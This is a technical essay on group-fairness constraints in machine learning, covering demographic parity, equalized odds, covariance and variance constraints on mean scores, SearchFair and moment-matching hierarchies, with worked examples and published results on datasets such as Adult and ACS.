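# Wasserstein and adversarial constraints for fair machine learning, and the limits of matching moments

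## Group fairness, model scores and where a correction can be made

Group fairness in machine learning concerns whether a predictive model gives comparable results for different groups of people, such as men and women, and how to change the model if it does not. Banks, employers and courts use such models when they decide on loans, jobs and bail. Researchers have proposed many definitions of "comparable". One demanding definition requires a model's outputs to have the same distribution in every group, but many methods only make the averages equal.

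Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans with known outcomes, where Y = 1 if the borrower repaid and Y = 0 if they defaulted. For each new applicant, the model takes in features X (income, debts, years in the current job) and outputs a score S between 0 and 1, usually an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a chosen threshold τ, so the decision Ŷ is 1 if S > τ and 0 otherwise. A group is the set of people who share a value of a protected attribute A, such as sex or race. Below, a and b stand for two such values.

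Deleting A from the features does not solve the problem, because other features carry much of the same information. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach ineffective for that reason. Most methods therefore compare the model's outputs across groups.

### The criteria

The lender's approval rate in group a is P(S > τ | A = a), the probability that a score exceeds τ given that the person belongs to group a. The parity gap at τ is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

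gap(τ) = | P(S > τ | A = a) − P(S > τ | A = b) |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when this gap is zero for every pair of groups a and b at the threshold in use. In terms of decisions, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The definition does not constrain the gap at any other threshold. The following invented example has five applicants in each group.

| Group | Scores | Approved at τ = 0.35 | Approved at τ = 0.50 | Approved at τ = 0.75 |
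|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| b | 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves three of the five applicants in each group and satisfies demographic parity exactly. At 0.75, it approves two applicants from group a and none from group b, a gap of 40 percentage points. At 0.35, the gap is also 40 percentage points, but it favours group b.

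Thresholds change in practice. A university with 500 places admits its 500 best-scoring applicants, so the cut-off depends on how many people apply that year. A lender that expects a recession demands a higher score, and it may already use different cut-offs for credit cards and mortgages. Parity that held at the old threshold can disappear at the new one, even though the model is the same.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, responded with a stricter condition that they named strong demographic parity:

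P(S > τ | A = a) = P(S > τ | A = b) for every threshold τ and every pair of groups

This means S and A are statistically independent, so knowing a person's group would not help anyone guess the score. The lender could then set any threshold without creating a gap between the groups.

Neither kind of parity involves Y, the actual outcome. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced, does. It compares groups separately among people who would repay and among people who would default:

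P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, the quantity on each side is the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers the lender approves. For y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters the lender approves. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The version of equalized odds for scores requires S to be independent of A among people with the same Y, which ensures that equalized odds holds at every threshold.

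Demographic parity and equalized odds usually exclude each other. The reason takes one line of algebra, which del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, set out. A group's approval rate is its share of good borrowers times the true positive rate, plus its share of defaulters times the false positive rate. If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same two rates, and subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

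gap = | p_a − p_b | × | true positive rate − false positive rate |

where p_a and p_b are the groups' base rates, meaning their shares of good borrowers. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, and the lender approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters in both. The approval rates come to 78% and 66%, a gap of 12 points. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if the model cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones.

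So we have to choose a criterion, and demographic parity is one contested option among several. Others include predictive parity (approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group) and calibration (people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group). Hardt and colleagues consider demographic parity "seriously flawed", partly because it can rule out even a perfectly accurate model. Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If Y records whom a manager chose to promote, a model with equal error rates measured against Y can still reproduce the manager's prejudices.

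The four-fifths rule in US employment practice is a rough version of demographic parity. Under the rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group counts as evidence of adverse impact. Because the rule uses a ratio, a smaller parity gap can fail while a larger one passes. Rates of 10% and 7% fail with a gap of 3 points, while rates of 90% and 75% pass with a gap of 15. The rule's legal basis has become uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection, which contain the rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines.

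### Distributions, quantiles and moments

Scores range from 0 to 1, and the cumulative distribution function F_a(s) is the share of group a with a score of s or less. In the table, F_a(0.50) = 0.4, because two of the five people in group a score 0.50 or below. The approval rate at τ is 1 − F_a(τ), and the parity gap is |F_a(τ) − F_b(τ)|, the vertical distance between the two groups' curves at τ. Strong demographic parity means that the curves coincide.

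We read quantiles from the same curve in the other direction, from share to score. The quantile Q_a(u) is the score below which a share u of group a falls. For a finite group, it is usually defined as the smallest score s for which F_a(s) is at least u. The 0.8 quantile is 0.80 in group a and 0.65 in group b, and the medians (the 0.5 quantiles) are 0.60 and 0.55. Two groups have the same distribution exactly when all their quantiles agree. The Wasserstein distance compares two groups by how far apart their scores are at matching quantiles.

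The k-th moment in group a is a single number, E[S^k | A = a], the group's average of the score raised to the power k. The first moment is the mean, and the second moment minus the square of the mean is the variance, which measures spread. Both groups in the table have a mean of 0.55, but their second moments are 0.385 and 0.316, and their variances are 0.082 and 0.013. Moment matching requires chosen moments to be equal across groups. If only the mean scores must match, a lender can meet the requirement while approving 40% of one group and none of the other.

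All these quantities have a true value for the population of possible applicants and an estimate from the people in the data. A method that equalizes scores on the training data works with the estimates, which can be far from the true values when a group is small.

### Where to intervene

A correction can be made at any of the three steps in training and using a model: assembling the data, fitting the model to them, and scoring new people.

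Data repair, or pre-processing, changes the training data before a model is trained. A lender might give more weight to the kinds of record that are rare in one group, or alter the features so that the two groups' incomes and debts follow similar distributions. It could also replace the features with a representation that carries as little information about the group as possible. Ordinary models can then be trained on the repaired data, which is convenient when several teams share them. But the repair affects the scores only indirectly, because whoever carries it out does not yet know how the model will use the features.

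In-processing changes the training itself. An ordinary training algorithm looks for the model parameters θ that minimize a loss L(θ), a measure of prediction error. The fair version minimizes

L(θ) + λ D(θ)

where D(θ) measures how much the groups' scores differ and the weight λ sets how much that difference matters relative to error. With λ = 0 the result is the ordinary model. A very large λ pushes the model towards similar scores for all groups at whatever cost in accuracy. Everything depends on the choice of D. It can be the difference between group means, a Wasserstein distance, or the success of an adversary, a second model that tries to guess a person's group from the score. Some methods impose a hard limit on D instead of a penalty. The algorithm needs to know people's groups during training but not necessarily afterwards. Jiang and colleagues built one version of their method without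 the protected attribute among its features, since the law may forbid a lender to use it when deciding on an application.

Score repair, or post-processing, adjusts a trained model's output without changing the model. The simplest form gives each group its own threshold. With the scores in the table, a lender who wants to approve 40% of each group can use 0.75 for group a and 0.60 for group b. A fuller repair replaces every score so that the new scores follow the same distribution in every group. Both methods need only the score and the person's group, not the features or the model's internals, so they suit a lender that buys its scores from another company. However, the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and two people with identical scores can receive different decisions.

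### The datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. The sizes of the first four below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built the five tasks whose names begin with ACS from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau.

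| Dataset | Rows | Positive label | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | income above $50,000 | 25% |
| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers | good credit risk | 70% |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 bank clients | subscribes to a term deposit | 12% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | high rate of violent crime | 30% or 6%, depending on the cut-off |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 people | income above $50,000 | 37% |
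| ACSPublicCoverage | 1,138,289 people | has public health insurance | 30% |
| ACSMobility | 620,937 people | same address as a year earlier | 74% |
| ACSEmployment | 3,236,107 people | employed | near half (larger class 57%) |
| ACSTravelTime | 1,466,648 people | commute longer than 20 minutes | 44% |

The last column is needed to interpret any result. On Bank Marketing, a model that gives everyone a score of 0 approves nobody, so its parity gap is zero at every threshold, and it is still right 88% of the time. A model with a 12% error rate and perfect parity on that dataset therefore only matches this constant model.

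Adult, which dates from a 1994 US survey, is by far the most popular dataset; Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. They also found a flaw in its label, which records whether a person earned more than $50,000. That income was at the 76th percentile in the US in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so the large majority of people in those groups have a negative label. A plain logistic regression is right for 85% of people overall and for 92.7% of women, although models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult alone may well understate how much accuracy is lost in reaching parity.

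German Credit is very small and dates from 1973–75. Researchers often use sex as its protected attribute, but Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the dataset's coding makes it impossible to recover a customer's sex accurately. Age is a safer choice, and Jiang and colleagues split the customers at 30. They formed five age groups for Bank Marketing, which covers a Portuguese bank's campaigns from 2008 to 2013. Their version has 41,188 rows, and other papers may use other versions, so figures need not match across papers.

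Each row in the Communities and Crime dataset is a community, and the groups are communities with a larger or smaller share of residents of some race. Jiang and colleagues label a community positive if its crime rate is above the 70th percentile, so about 30% are positive. Le Quy and colleagues instead require a rescaled crime rate above 0.7, which only 122 communities have.

The ACS tasks are much larger and newer, and they cover every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. Many papers use a single state. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), for instance, uses the 195,665 Californian rows of ACSIncome for 2018. A large dataset can still be an easy test of a fairness correction. When Cruz and Hardt kept only Black and white respondents, their most accurate models for ACSMobility and ACSEmployment came within 0.01 of equalized odds without any fairness constraint,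 so there was almost no disparity left to correct.

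## Matching group averages and how it fails

Each decision is coded as 1 or 0, so a group's mean decision is its approval rate, and demographic parity holds exactly when these means are equal across groups. If a training algorithm could work with the decisions themselves, matching averages would be enough to achieve demographic parity.

Training usually can't constrain decisions directly. A typical algorithm changes the model's parameters in small steps down the slope of the objective, and decisions have no useful slope. If the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's score rises from 0.42 to 0.43, the decision is still no and the approval rate stays the same. The rate jumps when somebody crosses the threshold and is otherwise flat. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for linear models, so nobody knows a method that solves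 every large case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore replace the decision with a smoother quantity, called a surrogate. The simplest surrogate is the score itself, but equal mean scores, unlike equal mean decisions, don't guarantee parity.

### Two constraints on the mean score

A linear classifier computes a raw score f(x) by taking a weighted sum of a person's features, with weights θ, and adding a constant b, the intercept. The raw score can be any number, and the decision is yes if it is above 0. Logistic regression then maps the raw score to the range from 0 to 1, where a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5.

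Zafar, Valera and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints* (2015), a paper they published at a conference in 2017, limited the covariance between the raw score and group membership. Let z_i be 1 if person i belongs to group a and 0 if they belong to group b, and let z̄ be the mean of z_i, which is group a's share of the N people in the training data. The constraint is

| (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) f(x_i) | ≤ c

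where c is a tolerance. Since f is linear in the parameters, the constraint is convex. If the loss is convex too, as it is in logistic regression, the algorithm cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) used a close relative of this constraint. They wrote it for equal opportunity, so their sum covers only people with Y = 1, but Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, give the version for demographic parity:

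| (1/N) Σ (s_i / p_i) f(x_i) | ≤ ε

Here s_i is +1 in group a and −1 in group b, and p_i is the share of the training data that belongs to person i's group.

Both formulas compare mean raw scores. Write N_a and N_b for the sizes of the groups and m_a and m_b for their mean raw scores. In the second formula, each member of group a contributes f(x_i)/N_a and each member of group b contributes −f(x_i)/N_b, so the sum is m_a − m_b. In the first, the factor z_i − z̄ equals N_b/N for members of group a and −N_a/N for members of group b. Adding everyone up gives

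covariance = (N_a N_b / N²) × (m_a − m_b)

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states the same identity. The constant in front matters when choosing c. Adult has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, which makes the constant 0.22. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) splits the Bank Marketing clients into two age groups of 39,210 and 1,978, which makes the constant 0.046. A covariance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a gap between the groups' mean raw scores of 0.045 on Adult and 0.22 on Bank Marketing.

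Zafar and colleagues reasoned that if a model has equal approval rates, its covariance will be close to zero in a large enough training set. That is true if the raw scores have the same distribution in both groups, but equal approval rates at one threshold do not guarantee it. Suppose one group has scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, yet the means are 0.65 and 0.50. A tight constraint on the means would reject this model even though it satisfies demographic parity.

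### Equal means with unequal approval rates

The opposite error, where the means agree but the model is plainly unfair, is more worrying. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Group a has five people, with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and group b has six people who all score 0.5. Both means are 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, a lender approves 20% of group a and everyone in group b. At 0.60, it still approves 20% of group a but nobody in group b.

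We can see what went wrong by writing the mean in terms of approval rates. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its approval rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The difference between two means is therefore

E[S | A = a] − E[S | A = b] = ∫ [ P(S > τ | A = a) − P(S > τ | A = b) ] dτ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The quantity in brackets is the parity gap with its sign kept, positive where group a has the higher approval rate and negative where group b does. In the example, group b leads by 80 percentage points between 0.4 and 0.5, and group a leads by 20 points between 0.5 and 0.9. The contributions are −0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.4, which cancel.

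So equal means require only that one group's advantages at some thresholds balance the other group's advantages at others. If the two approval curves are continuous and not identical, they must cross at some intermediate threshold, where parity holds. But the constraint does not ensure that the lender uses that threshold. The average absolute gap in the example is 0.16, and Han and colleagues prove that this average can never be smaller than the difference in means.

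Raw scores make the problem worse because they have no upper limit. One applicant with a raw score of 10 offsets a hundred with scores of −0.1, though the lender approves only that one applicant. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on real datasets and counted outliers, meaning people unusually far from the decision boundary. Outliers made up 7.61% of Adult, 0.82% of Bank Marketing, and 5.12% of COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants that records who reoffended within two years. Almost all the outliers had positive predictions.

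### The intercept

Lohaus and colleagues examined the linear constraints in 2020 and found that the intercept has no effect on them. The proof is short. Split the raw score into f(x) = g(x) + b. Adding b to everyone's raw score raises both group means by b, so

m_a(f) − m_b(f) = [m_a(g) + b] − [m_b(g) + b] = m_a(g) − m_b(g)

The intercept has a large effect on approvals, though, because raising everyone's raw score is the same as lowering the threshold. A training algorithm can therefore set the intercept for accuracy alone without affecting the constraint, even if this widens the parity gap. Lohaus and colleagues demonstrated this on 600 artificial data points by sliding a constrained classifier's boundary sideways, which changed the parity gap but not the value of the constraint.

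The intercept cancels exactly only for raw scores. If we squeeze the scores into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging them, and penalize the difference between the group means, the intercept does matter. But the gaps at different thresholds can still offset each other.

### Flexible models

A flexible model can satisfy a constraint on the means in many more ways than a linear model can, and some of them barely change the decisions. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from Adult with a kernel model, which computes a person's raw score from their similarity to people in the training data. They varied the tolerance of the fairness constraint and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Tightening the constraint reduced the parity gap on test data when regularization was strong, but had no effect when it was weak.

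Their explanation is that a flexible model can balance the means by moving the raw scores of a few selected people far enough. Everyone else's decision stays the same, so accuracy hardly drops and the disparity hardly shrinks.

The same pattern appears in their larger experiments, some of which follow. They required a mean gap of zero in training, chose the regularization for accuracy, and averaged the test results over ten repetitions. Sex is the protected attribute in both datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the label, and Dutch is a 2001 census, with high or low income as the label.

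| Dataset and model | Constraint | Gap in mean raw scores | Parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, kernel | none | 0.52 | 21 points | 18% |
| | covariance | 0.02 | 20 points | 18% |
| | SearchFair | 0.02 | 1 point | 24% |
| CelebA, linear | none | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| | covariance | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| | SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |
| Dutch, linear | none | 0.59 | 17 points | 19% |
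| | covariance | 0.03 | 3 points | 23% |
| | SearchFair | 0.05 | 2 points | 23% |
| Communities and Crime, kernel | none | 2.64 | 67 points | 14% |
| | covariance | 0.22 | 45 points | 20% |
| | SearchFair | 0.06 | 2 points | 32% |

On Adult, the covariance constraint nearly eliminated the gap in means but reduced the parity gap by only one point. The linear classifier also failed on CelebA, so using a simple model does not prevent the failure. SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' alternative, nearly achieved parity on CelebA, but its gap in means was almost as large as the uncorrected model's. A strict constraint on the means would therefore have ruled out the SearchFair model.

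The covariance constraint worked on the Dutch dataset with a linear model. With a kernel model on the same data, it reduced the parity gap only from 16 points to 13.

A fair objection to this experiment is that Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy, which favours flexible models, and these evade the constraint most easily. When they instead chose settings with the parity gap in mind, the linear constraints did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, although they still failed on CelebA with a linear model. They reply that it then becomes unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. I find this only partly convincing in practice, because a lender can measure the parity gap on held-out data and tune for it. But the lender then depends on that measurement, because the value of the constraint is a poor indicator of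 the gap.

### The guarantees

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that a small surrogate gap implies a small parity gap. Donini and colleagues showed that the parity gap is at most the mean gap plus a correction, which is small if people's raw scores are on average close to +1 or −1. Limiting that correction during training would make the problem non-convex again, so they checked it only after training. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the bound is unnecessary by then, because one can compute the parity gap directly.

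Wu and colleagues (2019) replaced the decision with one function that lies above it and another that lies below it, which in principle keeps the parity gap between two chosen limits. Lohaus and colleagues tried this method on their artificial dataset and found that no classifier satisfied the constraints unless the limits were wider than ±1.13. Limits that wide guarantee nothing, because a parity gap cannot exceed 1.

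### Measuring the whole distribution

The 2020 experiments measured the gap at a single threshold. In 2023, Han and colleagues re-evaluated common corrections by comparing entire score distributions. They trained a small four-layer neural network in three versions: without correction, with a penalty on the difference between the groups' mean scores, and with an adversary. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data.

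One of their measures is the area between the groups' density curves, which show how common each score is. This area is 0% if the curves coincide and 200% if they do not overlap. The other measure is the area between the cumulative curves, which equals both the unsigned parity gap averaged over all thresholds and the Wasserstein distance W1. The table gives their results for men and women in per cent or percentage points.

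| Dataset | Correction | Accuracy | Parity gap | Mean gap | Area between densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 85.52 | 21.84 | 25.93 | 98.62 |
| | mean penalty | 85.03 | 15.58 | 1.30 | 80.62 |
| | adversary | 76.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 87.92 |
| ACSEmployment | none | 81.78 | 5.49 | 6.73 | 42.18 |
| | mean penalty | 81.57 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 22.40 |
| | adversary | 77.71 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 3.67 |
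| ACSIncome | none | 81.78 | 9.14 | 7.97 | 14.74 |
| | mean penalty | 80.93 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 3.69 |
| | adversary | 78.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 2.54 |

On Adult, the mean penalty removed 95% of the mean gap but only 18% of the area between the densities. The parity gap was still more than 15 points, though anyone who judged the model by its mean gap would think the problem was almost solved.

ACSEmployment is a subtler case. The parity gap is also small there, about 1 point, but the average gap over all thresholds fell only from 7.12 to 3.30 points. The gap must therefore exceed 3 points at some other thresholds, and a user who moved the threshold could get one of these larger gaps.

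The mean penalty did well on ACSIncome. It reduced the average gap over all thresholds from 7.97 to 1.60 points, and both figures equal the corresponding mean gaps. They match because the sex with the larger share of scores above the threshold hardly ever changes as the threshold moves, so there are almost no gaps of opposite sign to cancel in the mean. In such a case, reducing the mean gap reduces the average gap by the same amount.

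The results for race on ACSIncome suggest that checking before training whether the groups' advantages cancel is not a reliable way to decide if the mean penalty can be used. Without a correction, the mean gap and the average gap were both 7.47 points. After training with the penalty, they were 1.66 and 2.48, so the penalty itself had produced a model in which the advantages partly cancel.

The adversary brought the distributions closer together in most cases but lowered accuracy considerably. On ACSEmployment, it reduced the average gap to 0.97 points and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. On Adult, grouped by race, the average gap was 20.03 points without a correction, 10.79 with the mean penalty and 2.60 with the adversary. Accuracy with the adversary was 80.03%.

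The adversary's result for sex on Adult is much less impressive. Its accuracy of 76.34% is barely better than that of rejecting everyone, which is right for about 75% of people. The area between the densities also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 43 points, probably because this measure doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. If a model gives nearly all men a score of 0.240 and nearly all women 0.245, the two narrow peaks may not overlap, and the area then approaches 200% even though the scores barely differ.

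When Han and colleagues varied the weight of each correction, the mean penalty generally kept more accuracy than the adversary, but it could not reduce the average gap as far. These rows therefore do not show that an adversary is the better choice at a given level of accuracy.

### Searching over the penalty weight

SearchFair uses a surrogate without trusting its value. Lohaus and colleagues minimize

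L(f) + λ R(f) + β Ω(f)

where Ω(f) is the regularization term, β is its weight, and R(f) is a convex surrogate for the signed parity gap. Leaving out the absolute value is essential. At λ = 0 the model might favour men, and as λ grows it shifts towards women and eventually favours them. The authors prove that under fairly mild conditions the true parity gap changes continuously along the way. If it is positive at one end and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere between.

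The algorithm finds that point by bisection. It trains one model with λ = 0 and one with λ = 1 and confirms that their parity gaps have opposite signs. It then trains a model at the midpoint, measures the actual parity gap on the training data, and keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes. Lohaus and colleagues used ten such rounds. The surrogate can be quite loose because it only has to push the model in the right direction.

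This solves the problem at one threshold, up to sampling error, but doesn't constrain the gap at other thresholds. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. SearchFair's 24% error on Adult matches that of a model that rejects everyone, and its 32% error on Communities and Crime is close to the constant model's 34%.

### Tighter surrogates

Another response, proposed by Yao and colleagues, is to use a surrogate that looks more like a decision: σ(w f(x)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and w controls its steepness. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so an applicant with an extreme raw score counts for at most one approval. As w grows, the curve approaches a step from 0 (no) to 1 (yes).

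If a surrogate of this kind is within γ of the actual decision for everyone, each group's average surrogate value is within γ of its approval rate. This guarantees that the parity gap exceeds the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state the bound with γ in place of 2γ, which is slightly too strong. If everyone in group a is approved with a surrogate value of 1 − γ and everyone in group b is rejected with a value of γ, the surrogate gap is 1 − 2γ and the parity gap is 1. No comparable bound holds for the raw score, which can be arbitrarily far from 0 and 1.

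This surrogate makes training harder because it is no longer convex. If w is very large, the curve is also nearly flat almost everywhere, so training again has little slope to follow. In tests with linear classifiers on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, Yao and colleagues got smaller parity gaps than with unbounded surrogates, at similar accuracy and with less variation between runs.

In 2025, Khatti and colleagues used such surrogates as hard constraints. They required one group's approval rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's, as in the four-fifths rule, and compared the required fraction with the one they got. An ordinary logistic curve missed the target by a wide margin because it rises too slowly. If a model's scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the distance to the threshold is never more than 0.5, so the surrogate stays between 0.38 and 0.62. After they multiplied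 the distance by 50, the two fractions matched closely. With a required fraction of 0.8, training accuracy on Adult was 81.4%. A covariance constraint could also raise the fraction, but there was no simple way to tell which tolerance would produce a given result.

Deza and colleagues started from the exact problem, in which each person has a decision variable that must be 0 or 1. Allowing fractions makes the problem tractable, but the algorithm can then set every variable to one half, which satisfies parity for any model, including one trained with no regard to fairness. They show that the linear and hinge surrogates are closely related to this weak relaxation. Their own convex version is tighter because it considers the prediction loss and the decisions together. It handles 2,000 people in about five seconds, whereas exact solutions with many thresholds are still impractical for more than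 about 100 people. On artificial data, however, it could not get the largest gap over 41 thresholds below 7 points without a further round of optimization.

Deza and colleagues also found an advantage of loose surrogates. A model that satisfies parity exactly at one threshold often places many people very close to it, so small changes in their features reverse the decisions and parity disappears on new data. Linear surrogates discourage this because they take into account how far each person is from the threshold. Deza and colleagues propose requiring parity at several thresholds during training, even if the lender will use only one. On CelebA, their convex model with 15 thresholds did about as well on new images as the exact solution for a single threshold, and it reached smaller parity gaps than the linear and hinge surrogates could.

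## Matching variances and higher moments

Two groups can have the same mean score while one group's scores are much more spread out. Requiring equal variances as well rules this out, but it doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose half of group a score 0.3 and half score 0.7, while 80% of group b score 0.4 and 20% score 0.9. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, yet their approval rates differ at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9.

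| Threshold | Approved in group a | Approved in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 20% |

Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the parity gap is 18 percentage points. The gap at a single threshold can be much larger. If group a were the mirror image of group b, with 80% of group a scoring 0.6 and 20% scoring 0.1, the means and variances would still agree, but a threshold of 0.5 would approve 80% of group a and 20% of group b.

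The third moments of the original two groups do differ (0.185 and 0.197), so a third constraint would catch this example.

### Variance constraints in a support vector machine

In *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, Olfat and Aswani (2017) added a variance constraint to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a wide margin. They wanted a small parity gap at every threshold and first derived a convex constraint for this. It was the same as Zafar and colleagues' constraint on mean raw scores, which Olfat and Aswani call "fairly weak".

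In the linear version, let w be the weights on the features, and let Σ_a and Σ_b be the features' covariance matrices in the two groups. The raw score then has variance wᵀΣ_a w in group a and wᵀΣ_b w in group b. The new constraint limits the difference to a tolerance s:

−s ≤ wᵀ(Σ_a − Σ_b)w ≤ s

This constraint is usually not convex, because some combinations of features vary more in group a and others vary more in group b. Olfat and Aswani use the eigenvectors of Σ_a − Σ_b to write the expression as one convex function minus another. They replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current weights, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat from the new weights. The procedure converges, but possibly only to a local optimum.

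One test of the variance constraint used 200 artificial points whose labels and groups had a correlation of 0.45. With this constraint, the two groups' raw scores had almost the same density, whereas the constraint on means left a visible difference. Other tests used 6,497 wines, grouped into reds and whites, and the German Credit dataset, grouped into renters and home owners. A light penalty on the variance difference often reduced the largest parity gap over all thresholds and improved the ranking of positive over negative cases. A heavy penalty reduced the gap further but made the ranking worse. Matching variances can therefore help in practice, although neither test on real data used a protected attribute such as sex or race.

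### How many moments it takes

Matching more moments reduces how much two distributions can differ, but slowly. According to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), if two distributions on a bounded interval have the same first k moments, the Wasserstein distance W1 between them is at most a constant times 1/k. For scores, W1 is the average absolute parity gap.

No better rate is possible. *Moments, Random Walks, and Limits for Spectrum Approximation* (2023) proves that, for every odd number ℓ, some pair of distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 has the same first ℓ − 1 moments and a W1 of at least 2/ℓ. The range of scores is half as long, so the average gap there is at least 1/ℓ. For ℓ = 3, we can write down such a pair:

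- in group a, two thirds score 0.25 and one third score 1;
- in group b, one third score 0 and two thirds score 0.75.

Both groups' scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, but the parity gap is 33 points at every threshold between 0 and 1. Matching four moments still allows an average gap of 20 points, and matching ten allows 9 points. Guaranteeing an average gap of less than one point would require matching about a hundred moments.

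### All the moments, level by level

If two groups have bounded scores and all their moments agree, their scores have the same distribution. Equal moments imply equal averages for every polynomial in the score. On the range from 0 to 1, polynomials can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including a steep ramp that is 0 up to the threshold and rises to 1 just above it. As the ramp gets steeper, its average over a group approaches that group's approval rate, so the approval rates must agree at every threshold. Boundedness matters because some unbounded distributions, such as the lognormal, share all their moments with other distributions.

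Aswani and Olfat (2019), in *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, turned this fact into a sequence of training problems. They start from a theorem about two bounded variables, here the score S and the protected attribute Z. The variables are independent if and only if

E[Z^m S^q] = E[Z^m] × E[S^q] for all whole numbers m and q from 1 upwards

The proof expands the joint moment generating function, E[exp(sZ + tS)] for numbers s and t, as a power series in the averages E[Z^m S^q]. If every average factorizes into E[Z^m]E[S^q], the whole function factorizes too, which is equivalent to Z and S being independent. Level (g, h) of the hierarchy minimizes the loss while keeping E[Z^m S^q] within a tolerance Δ_{m,q} of E[Z^m]E[S^q] on the training data, for m up to g and q up to h.

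With two groups, Z is 0 or 1 and all its powers are equal, so m = 1 is enough. The two sides then differ by the gap between the groups' q-th moments, multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. Level (1, 1) is the covariance constraint on means, level (1, 2) adds variances, and each later level adds one more moment. Larger values of m matter for attributes such as age.

For q = 1, the constraint is linear in the model's parameters. For q = 2, it is a difference of convex functions, as in the support vector machine. For larger q, it is a general polynomial. Convex approximations can solve polynomial problems to any desired accuracy, but they are often very large.

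The tolerances have to be positive. Even if the scores are independent of the group, sample moments almost never match exactly, and requiring exact equality can exclude every model except one that gives everybody the same score. Aswani and Olfat set the tolerances above the sampling error and let them shrink as the number of people n grows, while the number of levels increases in proportion to log n. They prove that the permitted models then converge to those whose scores are independent of the attribute, and that any limit of the trained models is as accurate as a model of that type with independent scores can be.

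Convergence is very slow, though. The bound on the remaining dependence falls like 1/log n, so halving its value at 1,000 people takes a million people. For a model with ten terms whose absolute values never exceed 1, the formula for the number of levels requires about 270,000 people for the first level and about 74 billion for the second. This formula is for the worst case, and low levels may work well on much smaller datasets, but the guarantee does not cover those cases.

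The guarantee also uses a measure of dependence that counts nearly equal scores as nearly fair. If everyone in group a scores 0.500 and everyone in group b scores 0.501, the measured dependence is small, but a threshold between the two scores approves all of group b and nobody in group a.

### Noise, and the case for two moments

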